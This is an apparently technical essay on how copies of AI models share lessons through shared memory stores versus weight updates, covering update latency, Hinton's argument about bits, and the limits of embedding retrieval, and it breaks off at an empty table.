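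Access to the transcripts matters because a program that reads only the notes can't detect when a clear, consistent note is wrong. In one of Anthropic's Pokémon tests, Claude had recorded a building's position incorrectly, and it kept relying on the note and falling into the same trap. Dreaming compared the note with the original log and corrected it, and Claude then got through.

Dreaming can also organise material into a wiki of linked pages. On 25 questions about a company's documents, Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with a wiki and search, against 53% with search alone. That is a small test, and the wiki brought no clear benefit on another task, where a single document usually held the answer.

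The customer figures are more dramatic and harder to interpret. Anthropic quotes the retailer Rakuten as reporting 97% fewer first-pass errors with memory, at 27% lower cost, and the document-checking company Wisedocs as reporting 30% faster verification. Anthropic also writes that the legal AI company Harvey found its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, Harvey must have started from about 17% or less. The figures come without descriptions of the tasks or of what else changed at the same time, so they show that companies find the feature useful but not how much a shared store contributes.

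### Different models reading one store

Agents built on different models can use the same text store, and an operator who replaces a model can keep the entries the old one wrote. Averaging weights, by contrast, depends on the models sharing an architecture and starting point.

Tablan and colleagues tested this by freezing the stores from the instruction condition and swapping them between models. Mistral Large rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with the store Claude Sonnet 5 had built, compared with 17.0% while building its own. Sonnet rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's store, so the stronger model also gained from a much weaker one's rules. However, the stores contained lessons from verified solutions to the same tasks used in the test, which makes them close to ideal material for transfer.

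Lessons can also pass between different agent programs, or harnesses. In *EpiCon*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) let two harnesses contribute to one bank of lessons in text and images. The second harness's contributions raised the first one's average score on eleven benchmarks by 2.6 points.

But text that another model can read may still be bad advice for it. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models memories distilled from earlier attempts at mathematics and programming problems. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 52.2% without memory, 60.0% with memory from its own attempts and 50.6% with memory from a 32-billion-parameter version of the same model. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters fell from 27.4% to 18.8% with the larger model's memory. The researchers argue that this happens because such memories mix knowledge of the task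 with the habits of the model that wrote them, including its preferred methods and typical mistakes. This can't be the only problem, because Llama's own memory also hurt it on simpler mathematics problems.

Their remedy is to have several models attempt the same problem, then compare a preferred attempt, usually a correct one, with the others. Each comparison produces an entry that names a principle to follow and an error to avoid, and records which models took part. A model then retrieves only entries that cover the same type of problem and come from comparisons it took part in, so the warnings concern mistakes it might make. This raised the smaller Qwen model to 67.0% on MATH500 and Llama to 42.4%. Over four benchmarks, the Qwen model's average rose from 57.1% to 71.6%. Memory built from comparing the model's own attempts raised the average to 67.5%, so most of the gain came from the comparison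 and the rest from involving another model.

The two studies probably disagree because their entries hold different kinds of information. A bank's rule for closing an account is equally true for every model, but the usefulness of advice on a probability problem depends on which mistakes the model reading it tends to make. The small models that Chang and colleagues used may also have been worse at ignoring advice that didn't suit them. Copies of one model have the same habits, so they largely avoid this problem until the operator switches to a new model and keeps the old store.

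### Lessons tied to one environment

Identical copies can still mislead one another if they work in different places. One agent's note that the kettle is on the left-hand counter is useless in another kitchen, but the rule that a kettle must be filled before it is heated applies in both. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores these two kinds of lesson separately. Each agent has a local memory for details of its environment. The system replaces specific objects in the reusable lessons with general roles, and moves a lesson to the global memory once enough evidence supports it.

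On ALFWorld, an agent using only local memory succeeded in 89.6% of tasks in rooms with unfamiliar layouts. Global memory alone gave 97.1%, and the two together gave 97.9%. Most of the benefit in a new place thus came from the general lessons in global memory, with local details adding a little. In familiar layouts, adding local memory to global memory raised success from 96.1% to 97.4%.

The test for moving a lesson counts the episodes that support or contradict it, across all agents. A lesson with one success and no failures has a perfect record but very little evidence behind it. Liao and colleagues therefore use the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of how often the lesson really holds. For a lesson that all s episodes support, the formula reduces to

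W = s / (s + z²)

At the chosen caution level, z² is about 2.7, and a lesson needs a score of at least 0.35. One supporting episode gives 0.27 and two give 0.42. When the evidence is mixed, two supporting episodes out of three are too few, but three out of four just pass. Using this score instead of the plain success rate cut the global memory from 736 entries to 426 and raised success in unfamiliar layouts by 1.4 percentage points.

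Under this rule, the note about `guests` would stay with the instance that wrote it until a second episode confirmed it. The rule would also delay the kind of rare lesson that an averaged weight update tends to lose, but only until one more instance ran into the same problem.

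## The argument that copies can share trillions of bits

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that copies of one model can exchange trillions of bits at a time, while people are limited to sentences. He is right that digital copies have a huge advantage over people, but the number of bits they can exchange doesn't settle how much they learn from one another, so a collective may still have reason to keep written notes.

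### Hinton's premises

Hinton has made the argument many times since 2023. Put together from his texts and talks, it runs as follows:

1. Digital copies of a model have identical weights and use them in the same way, whichever machine they run on.
2. Each copy can study different data and work out how it would change its weights, and the copies can then average those changes.
3. One such exchange moves trillions of bits, whereas a sentence carries a few hundred at most.
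4. Digital minds therefore pool what they learn far faster than people can.

Hinton's abstract for the talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* contains the first two premises and describes thousands of identical agents studying thousands of datasets. The numbers come mostly from interviews. In one transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he puts a sentence at perhaps 100 bits, human communication at about 10 bits a second and digital sharing at trillions of bits a second, which makes the machines billions of times better at sharing information. *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page of personal notes by nbaradar, quotes him putting a sentence at a few hundred bits. The abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page gives "millions of times" instead of billions. These differences hardly matter, because even if the lower figure were a thousand times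 too high, the machines would still have at least a thousandfold advantage.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, an event with probability p conveys −log₂ p bits, so less likely events convey more. In Hinton's example, a listener learns little from hearing "chips" after "fish and", and a lot more from hearing "cucumber". If the listener gives "chips" a probability of 0.9, the word conveys 0.15 bits. A word with a probability of one in a thousand conveys about 10 bits.

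### Which premises hold

The premise about identical weights is true, and it does not hold for people. Every brain is wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. Hinton came to see this difference as decisive while trying to design low-power analog computers for language models. Such a computer exploits the quirks of its own hardware, so it can pass on its knowledge only by having another computer imitate its outputs. He compares this process to education and calls it slow and painful.

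Averaging also works if the copies share a starting point. But Hinton goes too far when, according to MIT Sloan, he says that whenever one model learns anything, all the others know it. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes a podcast interview in which he calls the averaging "very democratic". This means that the other copies can outweigh a lesson that only one copy has learned.

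The count of bits is right as a measure of traffic, since a trillion weights at 16 bits each make 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes, per copy. The speed depends on the network. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a training run across distant sites in which sending 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average. That is about 0.6 billion bits a second, so "trillions of bits a second" requires the much faster links inside a data centre.

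The step from these premises to the conclusion is the weak point, because it relies on using the number of bits transferred as a measure of how much learning the copies share.

### Bits moved and bits learned

When a trainer sends its full weights to running copies, the copies already have most of what it sends. Miahi and Belilovsky compared the weights before and after each step of reinforcement learning, in the 16-bit form that running copies use, and found that about 99% of them had not changed. The gradient is nonzero for nearly every weight, but the 16-bit format can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, and a typical step changes a weight by only about 0.000003. A weight of 0.02 therefore needs about 26 steps in the same direction before its 16-bit value changes. The trainer keeps a more precise version of the weights, in which these small changes add up.

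Their software sends only the values that have changed. For a model with 7 billion weights, this cut each transfer from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the receiving copies still had exactly the same weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar hundredfold reduction from the same idea.

Copies can send far smaller messages if they train differently. *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models* (2023) introduces FedKSeed, which relies on seeds, short numbers from which a random-number generator produces the same long sequence on every machine. Each seed defines a direction in which to move all the weights. A device measures how steeply the loss changes in that direction and sends the result, a single number, with the seed. The other machines can then reconstruct the whole update from the two. Each round requires sending less than 18 kilobytes, or about 144,000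 bits, even though the update can alter all of the model's billions of weights.

A weight update can't give the copies more information about the world than the pooled attempts contain, because the trainer computes the new weights from the old ones, those attempts and some random numbers. The copies already have the old weights, and the random numbers contain no information about the world.

### How much a million attempts can teach

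Suppose a model with a trillion weights makes a million attempts at various tasks, and a program marks each one pass or fail. Each mark supplies at most one bit of information, so together they supply at most a million bits. At 16 bits per weight, sending the new weights to one copy takes 16 trillion bits, at least 16 million times as many as the marks supply.

Even a million is the best case, in which half the attempts pass. With a pass rate of p, a mark carries on average

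H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This comes to 0.47 bits when 90% of attempts pass, 0.08 when 1% pass, and nothing when they all fail.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* turns this intuition into a proof for policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning that includes GRPO. As before, an attempt τ contributes an update G = S · A, its advantage A times S = ∇ log π_θ(τ). Let R be the reward function, which the model doesn't know and has to learn about, and let h be the training history, including the current weights. Then

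I(G; R | h) ≤ I((S, A); R | h) = I(A; R | S, h) ≤ H(A)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and H(A) is the average information in the value of A. The steps are:

- Multiplying S by A can't add information about R that the two did not already contain. (This is the data-processing inequality.)
- Given the history, S is independent of R, because the model produces its attempt from its current weights before it has a score. Only A depends on R.
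- A can't reveal more about R than the information it contains.

If A can take B different values, its entropy H(A) is at most log₂ B bits. Each attempt therefore gives the model a small, fixed number of bits about what earns reward, however many weights the model has.

In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. An adapter with 3 million trainable weights had more than enough capacity for that, and training it worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's weights. By the same count, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from at most 5.3 million bits of reward. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that a model may have to write tens of thousands of tokens to get one such signal.

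In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights by adjusting only 13 numbers, or 208 bits in all. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 13-number update raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training every weight. Such a small update could work because the model had already learned most of the mathematics in its general training, perhaps including similar problems, so the update mainly had to make it use what it had learned.

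The limit of about one bit applies to the learning method, not to experience in general. Thinking Machines Lab notes that an algorithm that learns to predict its observations might learn much more from each attempt. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) argues that methods that keep only a policy and discard past observations lose information that would help them learn later. The claim that S and R are independent is also more convincing for a mathematics problem than for an agent's task in which tools return evidence of failure during the attempt, such as a calendar event with no participants.

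Training on the text of the attempts can supply more. Text typically carries about one bit of information per token for a language model, so a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each contain up to 10 billion bits in total. A model would absorb that much only if it memorised everything, and much of it would be useless. In text the model wrote itself, most of the bits record its own random choices. The material it can learn from comes from outside the model, and includes tool results, error messages and users' corrections.

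| What a collective sends or learns from | Bits |
|---|---|
| One copy of a trillion weights | 16 trillion |
| The text of a million attempts, 10,000 tokens each | up to 10 billion |
| Pass or fail marks for a million attempts | up to 1 million |
| The same marks if only 1% pass | about 81,000 |

Hinton's favourite example, copies of GPT-4 reading the internet, involves far more text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4 at about a trillion weights and its training data at about 10 trillion tokens. At one bit per token, the copies could learn 10 trillion bits over the whole run, so "trillions" is a fair description. But they exchange weight changes at every step. A step that processes 10 million tokens supplies only around 10 million bits, yet the copies still exchange a change for each of the roughly trillion weights.

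### Comparing weights with notes

Even with the corrected count, digital copies can share information far faster than people can. At Hinton's 10 bits a second, a person would need about 28 hours to communicate a million bits, and more than 30 years to communicate 10 billion.

The limit of 10 bits a second comes from human speech and reading, so comparing weight sharing with written notes between machines needs a separate argument. A server can process thousands of prompt tokens a second, which at one bit per token is hundreds of times faster. A thousand instances can also open the same note at once, whereas a human teacher explaining something to a thousand people has to wait for each of them to understand it.

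Counting bits may even favour the store. A full store in Anthropic's service holds roughly 50 million tokens, or about 50 million bits by the same measure, while a million pass or fail marks can supply at most 1 million bits. However, no instance could use the whole store on one task, and many of the entries would be irrelevant to it.

Identical weights also help when copies write notes to each other, because the writer and reader have the same background knowledge and the note can leave most of it out. If a model would otherwise use the field name `guests` in only one of a thousand calls to the calendar service, reading that name in a note conveys about 10 bits. Those 10 bits may be enough to correct every later call, which would make them more useful than a million bits about something the model rarely does.

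### What nobody can write down

The limits of written notes are a better argument for sharing weights than the size of the transfer, and Hinton makes much of this argument himself. A note can contain only what its writer has noticed and can express, but a lot of skill is tacit, meaning that whoever has it can't put it into words.

In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Hinton describes a yes-or-no question for which 600,000 weak regularities in the data point to yes and 300,000 equally weak ones point to no. The answer is clearly yes, but a full explanation would have to list all 900,000. Hinton was explaining why people struggle to understand neural networks, but his example also applies to sharing what a network has learned. If each regularity took 20 tokens to write down, a note covering this single question would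 run to 18 million tokens. Training can store the regularities' combined effect in the weights without anyone listing them.

Motor control is an obvious example of knowledge that is hard to put into words. Hinton's article *AI may soon outsmart humans* (PoliticsHome, 2024) lists it, with perception and reasoning by analogy, among the core skills that neural networks learn by adjusting connection strengths. The robots that learned to pack a phone into a box had to relate camera images to the movement of two arms, and advice to hold the box more firmly would convey very little of that skill. Taste in code is partly similar. A style guide can recommend short functions, but an experienced programmer's choice between two working edits depends on many small features of the surrounding code. A model trained on thousands of such choices can learn patterns that none of the programmers could state.

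A store can partly get around this by holding examples instead of rules, since an instance can imitate a good edit without being told why it is good. But the instance can take in only as many examples as fit in its context, and a skill that depends on hundreds of thousands of weak regularities will need more than that.

Tacit lessons can also be small. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained contain about as much information as one of Hinton's sentences, but it is hard to see how anyone could put what they encode into words. Weights are valuable to a collective because they can hold tacit lessons, and would be even if every update fitted into a few kilobytes.

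Hinton's argument shows that digital copies, unlike people, can take on one another's skills exactly and without teaching. It doesn't settle whether a collective should put a particular lesson into the weights or into a note. That depends on whether anyone can express the lesson in words, how many copies have encountered it, and how soon the others need it.

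## How long a lesson takes to reach the other copies

Until a lesson reaches them, the other copies go on making a mistake that one of them has already solved. This delay is the update latency. A new note can be ready in under a minute, while new weights take hours at best and often months. The total for each channel is roughly the sum of its parts:

T_weights = feedback + batch + training + testing + transfer + switching

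T_store = judging + writing + indexing + review + retrieval

### From feedback to a tested checkpoint

A developer first waits for evidence that an attempt worked. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor gets this evidence within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect the wait to grow as agents take on background tasks that users check only every few hours.

The developer then has to fill a batch, which takes less time with more copies. Cursor needs billions of tokens per cycle. If each instance handled 100,000 tokens an hour, 10,000 instances would produce a billion tokens in one hour, while 100 instances would need more than four days.

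Training time depends on how much the model has to learn. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* reports steps of under five minutes when training the GLM-5 model on software tasks, using 28 servers and 256 attempts per step. But a model rarely learns much from one step. LMSYS (2026) took 12 hours to train an adapter for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The training raised the model's score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, from 43.3% to 76.7%.

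Testing time varies even more. Cursor fits its test suites into a five-hour cycle, whereas OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 before launch, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*.

### Moving a trillion weights

Distributing the checkpoint inside a data centre takes seconds, even for a model with a trillion parameters. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* gives the size of such a model as 1,024 GiB, or about 1.1 terabytes. *Checkpoint Engine*, a tool from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, updates the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run models) in about 20 seconds. The number of GPUs makes little difference. In Moonshot's benchmarks, the update took 14.4 seconds on 16 GPUs and 16.0 seconds on 256.

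Other engineers have cut the time further. Many systems gather the weights on one GPU and broadcast them from there, so that GPU's network link limits the speed. In *fabric-lib*, Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead had 256 training GPUs write their shares of the weights directly into the memory of the 128 GPUs that run the model. Updating a trillion parameters this way took 1.3 seconds, most of it spent reassembling weights that the trainer had split between GPUs and waiting for slower GPUs to catch up. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports that a similar approach cut the update time for Kimi K2 from 53 seconds to 7.2.

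The receiving servers also have to stop at the same point. In Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026), direct transfers cut the time to update a 1.6-terabyte model from 86.1 seconds to 9.3. Coordinating the pause could take three to six of those 9.3 seconds. Having the servers check more often cut the total to 3.9 seconds.

Even a 20-second transfer would take up only about 0.1% of Cursor's five-hour cycle, so moving the weights adds little to the delay before a lesson reaches users. Transfer time matters more inside a training run, where an 86-second transfer would equal more than a quarter of a five-minute step.

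Distance can make the transfer slow again. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a link that took 14 minutes to carry 62 gigabytes. At that rate, the full trillion-parameter checkpoint would take about four hours. Sending only the changed values, as Jiang describes in *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter*, would cut that to a few minutes.

Finally, instances have to switch to the new version. Servers already running can load it in place, but new ones take longer to start. NVIDIA cut the start-up time for DeepSeek-V4 Pro from 8 minutes to 1 minute 44 seconds by copying the weights from a running server. Sessions in progress can finish on the old weights or switch to the new ones partway through. Prime Intellect's training software switches them partway through, so a single attempt may contain text from several versions of the model.

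### Five hours or several months

A lesson could take nearly ten hours to reach the other copies even though Cursor's cycle takes five, because an instance that meets a problem just after Cursor closes a batch has to wait for the next cycle.

General-purpose models change much less often. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) observed that Cursor updated its Tab model several times a day, but that no lab had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 seven weeks later. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, GPT-6 Astra came nearly two months after GPT-5.6 became generally available, and it went to selected organisations first.

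The delay is longer than the interval between releases suggests because developers stop collecting general training data well before launch. APIYI (2026), a reseller of model access, gives 30 April 2026 as GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff, at least four months before its September release. If an interface changed in May, an instance could learn about the change only from its context, unless OpenAI had taught it to the model separately.

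Seven weeks is more than 200 times as long as Cursor's cycle. Cursor can move faster partly because it updates one product for one kind of work and gets constant feedback from its users' reactions. A general release has to work for many more uses, so more can go wrong.

### From an outcome to a retrieved entry

A lesson can be added to a shared memory store without waiting for a batch, a training run or a new checkpoint, but it may still have to wait for feedback. An instance that reads back a calendar event it created can find out within seconds that nobody was invited. If it finds out only when a user complains, the wait for feedback is as long as it would be with weight updates.

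Writing a lesson to shared memory is fast once the outcome is known. In *Learning to Share* (Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), a language model summarised each step of an agent's work in 15 to 20 words, using about 750 tokens per summary. A second, smaller model decided whether to share the step, and its decisions took about 0.2% of the total running time. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues, 2026) proposes saving the raw experience and extracting what is useful only when a later task needs it. This removes most of the work of writing, but each copy that reads the memory has to wait for the extraction.

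Indexing makes an entry searchable. A short note needs only one pass through an embedding model, but operators may update large collections on a schedule. Google re-indexes its developer documentation within 24 hours of a change to a service, according to SD Times' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6*. A correction could take longer to reach coding assistants that relied only on that documentation than a new checkpoint takes to reach Composer's users.

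Review can delay a lesson by only seconds if the check is automatic, or by as long as a person takes to do it. A process that works across past sessions, such as dreaming, can correct a note only when someone runs it. Requiring a second instance to confirm each lesson may add little delay in a large collective, if instances notice when they encounter the problem the lesson addresses.

The last part of the delay is the wait until another instance retrieves the entry. This wait does no harm while the instance has no use for the lesson, but it is harmful if the instance searches only at the start of a long task and the entry appears just afterward.

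### Sharing results before the task is over

*Learning to Share* tests a shared store fast enough to help agents that are still working on the same task. Fioresi and colleagues ran three teams of agents in parallel on each task, and a language model combined their answers. Without sharing, the teams often repeated one another's web searches and code. With the shared store, every team could read summaries of steps from all three teams and open any step in full.

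The small model that chose which steps to share was trained with reinforcement learning. It received a reward when the final answer was good, with a bonus for steps that a team later opened, and a penalty discouraged it from sharing everything. Fioresi and colleagues tested the system on AssistantBench and GAIA, two benchmarks of long tasks that require web searches and other tools.

| Benchmark and model | Time without sharing | Time with sharing | Accuracy without sharing | Accuracy with sharing |
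|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, GPT-5.1 | 1,389 s | 882 s | 24.0% | 26.7% |
| GAIA, GPT-5.1 | 1,005 s | 781 s | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| AssistantBench, Qwen3-32B | 2,239 s | 1,479 s | 14.7% | 20.3% |
| GAIA, Qwen3-32B | 1,569 s | 892 s | 24.8% | 30.4% |

Sharing cut the average time per task by 22 to 43%. The gains in accuracy are less certain, especially for GPT-5.1 on GAIA, where the gain of 1.2 percentage points amounts to two tasks out of 165.

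Sharing also helped with other numbers of teams, without retraining the small model. On GAIA, it cut the time for five teams from 2,034 seconds to 1,234 and raised their accuracy from 25.4% to 31.6%. For ten teams, it cut the time from 3,411 seconds to 2,521 and raised accuracy from 22.4% to 29.1%. Ten teams that shared were still slower and less accurate than five that shared, so adding teams did not always help.

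In these tests, tasks lasted 13 to 42 minutes on average, depending on the benchmark, the model and the number of teams, and a useful result reached another team before the task ended. Even a five-hour weight update would have arrived long after the teams had answered. But the software clears the store after each task, so the results can't help with later ones.

### Counting the failures while a fix spreads

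Suppose 10,000 instances use an interface that has just changed, and one of them works out the solution at the start. Each instance encounters the change once every 10 hours, so together they encounter it 1,000 times an hour. Every encounter fails unless the instance has that lesson.

If a problem causes 1,000 failures an hour, a weight update that takes five hours and then fixes it completely allows 5,000 failures. A store entry that takes one minute allows only about 17 failures before it becomes available, but if instances then retrieve it successfully only 80% of the time, 200 failures an hour continue. After five hours, the store's total is about 1,010. The two totals meet after about 25 hours, and from then on the weight update has the lower total.

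More generally, let λ be the number of encounters per hour, r the share of retrievals that succeed, and T_w and T_s the delays for the weights and the store. The totals are equal at time t when

λT_w = λT_s + (1 − r)λ(t − T_s)

which gives

t = T_s + (T_w − T_s) / (1 − r)

The rate λ cancels out, so a collective ten times as large would have ten times as many failures through either channel, but the totals would still meet after 25 hours if the delays stayed the same. If retrieval succeeds 95% of the time, the store has fewer total failures for about 100 hours. If the fix has to wait seven weeks for the next general release, the store has fewer for about eight months even at 80%, and by then the interface may have changed again.

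The assumption of a complete fix favours the weight update. If the update prevented only 90% of failures, the two methods' total failures would be equal after about 45 hours, and if it prevented 80% or fewer, its total would always stay higher than the store's. An operator can also use both, so that the note limits failures to about 1,010 during the first five hours and a complete weight update then stops the rest.

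Both channels are slower when the failure is hard to notice, as with the calendar service that confirmed events nobody had been invited to. If only one encounter in 100 revealed the problem, the copies would typically fail about 100 times, in about six minutes, before they had a lesson to share through either channel.

### What it costs to go faster

Each delay in a weight update gives the developer time to collect better information. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user judges a finished result instead of a single edit. Training on the user's first reaction is faster but loses that clarity. Smaller batches are also noisier. Collecting for a quarter of the time gives a quarter of the attempts, which doubles the random error in the average gradient.

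A trainer can save time by updating the model while slow attempts are still running, as Prime Intellect does. At five minutes per update, a three-hour attempt would span about 36 versions of the weights. Prime Intellect's software drops attempts that began too many versions ago, so a strict limit would tend to discard lessons from the longest tasks.

Cutting the testing is riskier because every copy receives the same checkpoint. Small regressions take many tests to detect. Suppose two equally good versions each attempt 1,000 tasks and succeed about half the time. If their results are independent, chance typically produces a difference of about 2.2 percentage points, enough to hide a real drop of one point. With 10,000 tasks each, the typical difference is about 0.7 points.

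The fastest policy for a store is to admit everything. When Fioresi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, AssistantBench tasks took 784 seconds, faster than with the trained filter, but accuracy fell to 23.0%, slightly below the score without sharing. On GAIA, accuracy dropped from 47.9% without sharing to 44.2%. On AssistantBench, the trained filter avoided the loss while still admitting about 85% of the teams' steps.

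Fast sharing also lets one unusual event influence many copies. Yamanaka and colleagues, of the storage maker Kioxia, argue that frequent weight updates are too slow and expensive for learning on the fly. But they also warn that a retrieved experience can affect an agent as if its learning rate were close to 1, so one example has nearly its full effect at once. If a service fails at random, a note from one unlucky attempt could lead every copy that reads it to avoid the service. They recommend combining several relevant experiences first, which means waiting for more to accumulate.

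Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how long a wrong entry would otherwise stay in use. In the interface example, holding back a correct entry for an hour causes 800 extra failures, because 80% of the 1,000 encounters would have succeeded with it. Suppose one entry in ten is wrong, each wrong entry also causes 800 extra failures an hour, and an hour's review catches every error. Skipping the review then causes fewer failures only if wrong entries are removed in less than nine hours on average.

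## The cost of finding and reading the right entry as a store grows

A lesson can be in the store within a minute, but it helps another instance only if that instance finds it among all the other entries. Each time an instance consults the store, the software searches an index, and the model reads the entries that come back and decides which of them, if any, fits its task. Search time grows so slowly that it seldom matters, and retrieval can keep the amount the model reads nearly constant. Choosing correctly gets harder as the store fills with similar entries.

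### Searching the index

Nearest-neighbour search looks for the stored vectors most similar to the query vector. The exact method compares the query with every entry, so the work is proportional to nd for n entries with d dimensions each. One of Anthropic's stores can hold up to 2,000 entries. With 1,000 dimensions each, searching that many takes 2 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in about a millisecond. Searching a billion such entries would take a trillion multiplications.

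Approximate indexes skip most of the comparisons. One kind sorts the vectors into clusters in advance. If a million entries form 1,000 clusters, the software compares the query with the 1,000 cluster centres, then with the 10,000 or so entries in the ten nearest clusters. That takes about 11,000 comparisons instead of a million.

Another kind of index links each vector to a few dozen of its neighbours. The best known is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). The search starts at one vector, moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the query, and repeats this until no neighbour is closer than the current vector. Extra layers with fewer vectors and longer links let the first few moves cover most of the distance. The number of moves grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of entries, so searching a billion entries takes only about one and a half times as many moves as searching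 a million.

In exchange, the search sometimes misses the nearest entry, for example because it lies just inside a cluster that the software didn't open. Opening more clusters or following more links makes such misses rarer but takes longer.

*Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a typical search over 200 agent skills at 9 to 11 milliseconds, depending on the method. The agents then worked on each task for more than ten minutes, so even a search a hundred times slower, at about a second, would have added little to the total time.

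### What a single vector can retrieve

A fast search is no use if it can't return the right entries. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions the vectors need if every possible set of k entries is to be the top result for some query. They give every vector length 1 and require a safety margin γ, so that the query for a set scores each entry in the set at least 2γ above every entry outside it. Then

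C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, so d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k entries. The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space:

- Any two different sets each contain an entry that the other lacks. One set's query must prefer the first of these entries by 2γ, and the other set's query must prefer the second by 2γ. This forces the two query vectors to lie at least 2γ apart.
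- Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ.
- A ball's volume in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ of the small balls fit.

With γ = 0.1 and a million entries, the vectors need at least 12 dimensions to be able to return any pair of entries, 52 for any set of ten, 425 for any set of 100 and 3,296 for any set of 1,000. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096. An instance that retrieves ten notes is far from this limit, but one that needs all thousand records of a certain kind may be past it.

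The bound is only a minimum, but Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a dimension proportional to k log n is enough to get close to the best possible margin. That dimension grows much faster with the number of entries a query has to return (k) than with the size of the store (n).

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset, LIMIT, to show the problem in practice. It contains 50,000 short texts, each listing things that one person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?". Each question has exactly two right answers, drawn from the same 46 texts, and together the questions cover almost every pair of those texts. On this seemingly trivial task, the best single-vector model returned only 18.9% of the right texts in its first 100 results. When the store held only the 46 texts, the best model found 54.3% of the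 right ones in its first two results.

The number of dimensions can't explain this failure, because 12 are enough for the 46 texts when the researchers fit the vectors directly to the answers. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, found a better explanation, which is that a good query vector nearly always exists but the model hasn't learned to produce it. They kept the document vectors fixed and searched, for each question, for a query vector that scores every right document above every wrong one. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, the vectors they found retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. The models that turn questions into vectors rarely reached 50%, even after fine-tuning. On LIMIT, one fine-tuned model learned its training questions perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right texts for new ones.

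Three other kinds of retrieval do much better on LIMIT, each with a cost of its own:

- Keyword search amounts to a vector with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary. BM25, a standard method, put 93.6% of the right texts in its first 100 results. On the 46-text version, its score fell by 89% when the researchers replaced the words in the texts with synonyms.
- Multi-vector models keep a vector for every token and add up each query token's best match. One found 54.8% of the right texts without special training. Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, and it then found 99.8% for new questions. Its index has to hold many vectors per entry. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, proved that for one family of queries and documents, single vectors must be exponentially large to rank the documents correctly, while multi-vector embeddings of polynomial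 size are enough.
- A reranker reads the query and the candidate texts together. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the 46 texts and all 1,000 questions at once, answered every one correctly. Reading a whole store this way would be far too slow, so systems use rerankers on a shortlist.

These results suggest combining search methods in a shared store. Keyword search can find the note about the calendar service by the exact words `attendees` and `guests`, but a user who asks to "set up a call with Priya" uses neither word. The queries that Spark stores with its lessons help with such requests.

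### Reading the results

An instance could avoid retrieval altogether by loading the entire store into its context. Liu and colleagues compared this with retrieval on SkillsBench, a set of 87 technical tasks such as financial modelling and earthquake analysis. One retrieval method ranks skills by embedding similarity alone. The other, Graph-of-Skills, also matches keywords and follows links between skills. Both return at most eight skills and 12,000 characters. These are the results with the model GPT-5.2 Codex, where the score is the average reward out of 100:

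| Skills in library | Tokens, all loaded | Tokens, similarity | Tokens, Graph-of-Skills | Score, all loaded | Score, similarity | Score, Graph-of-Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
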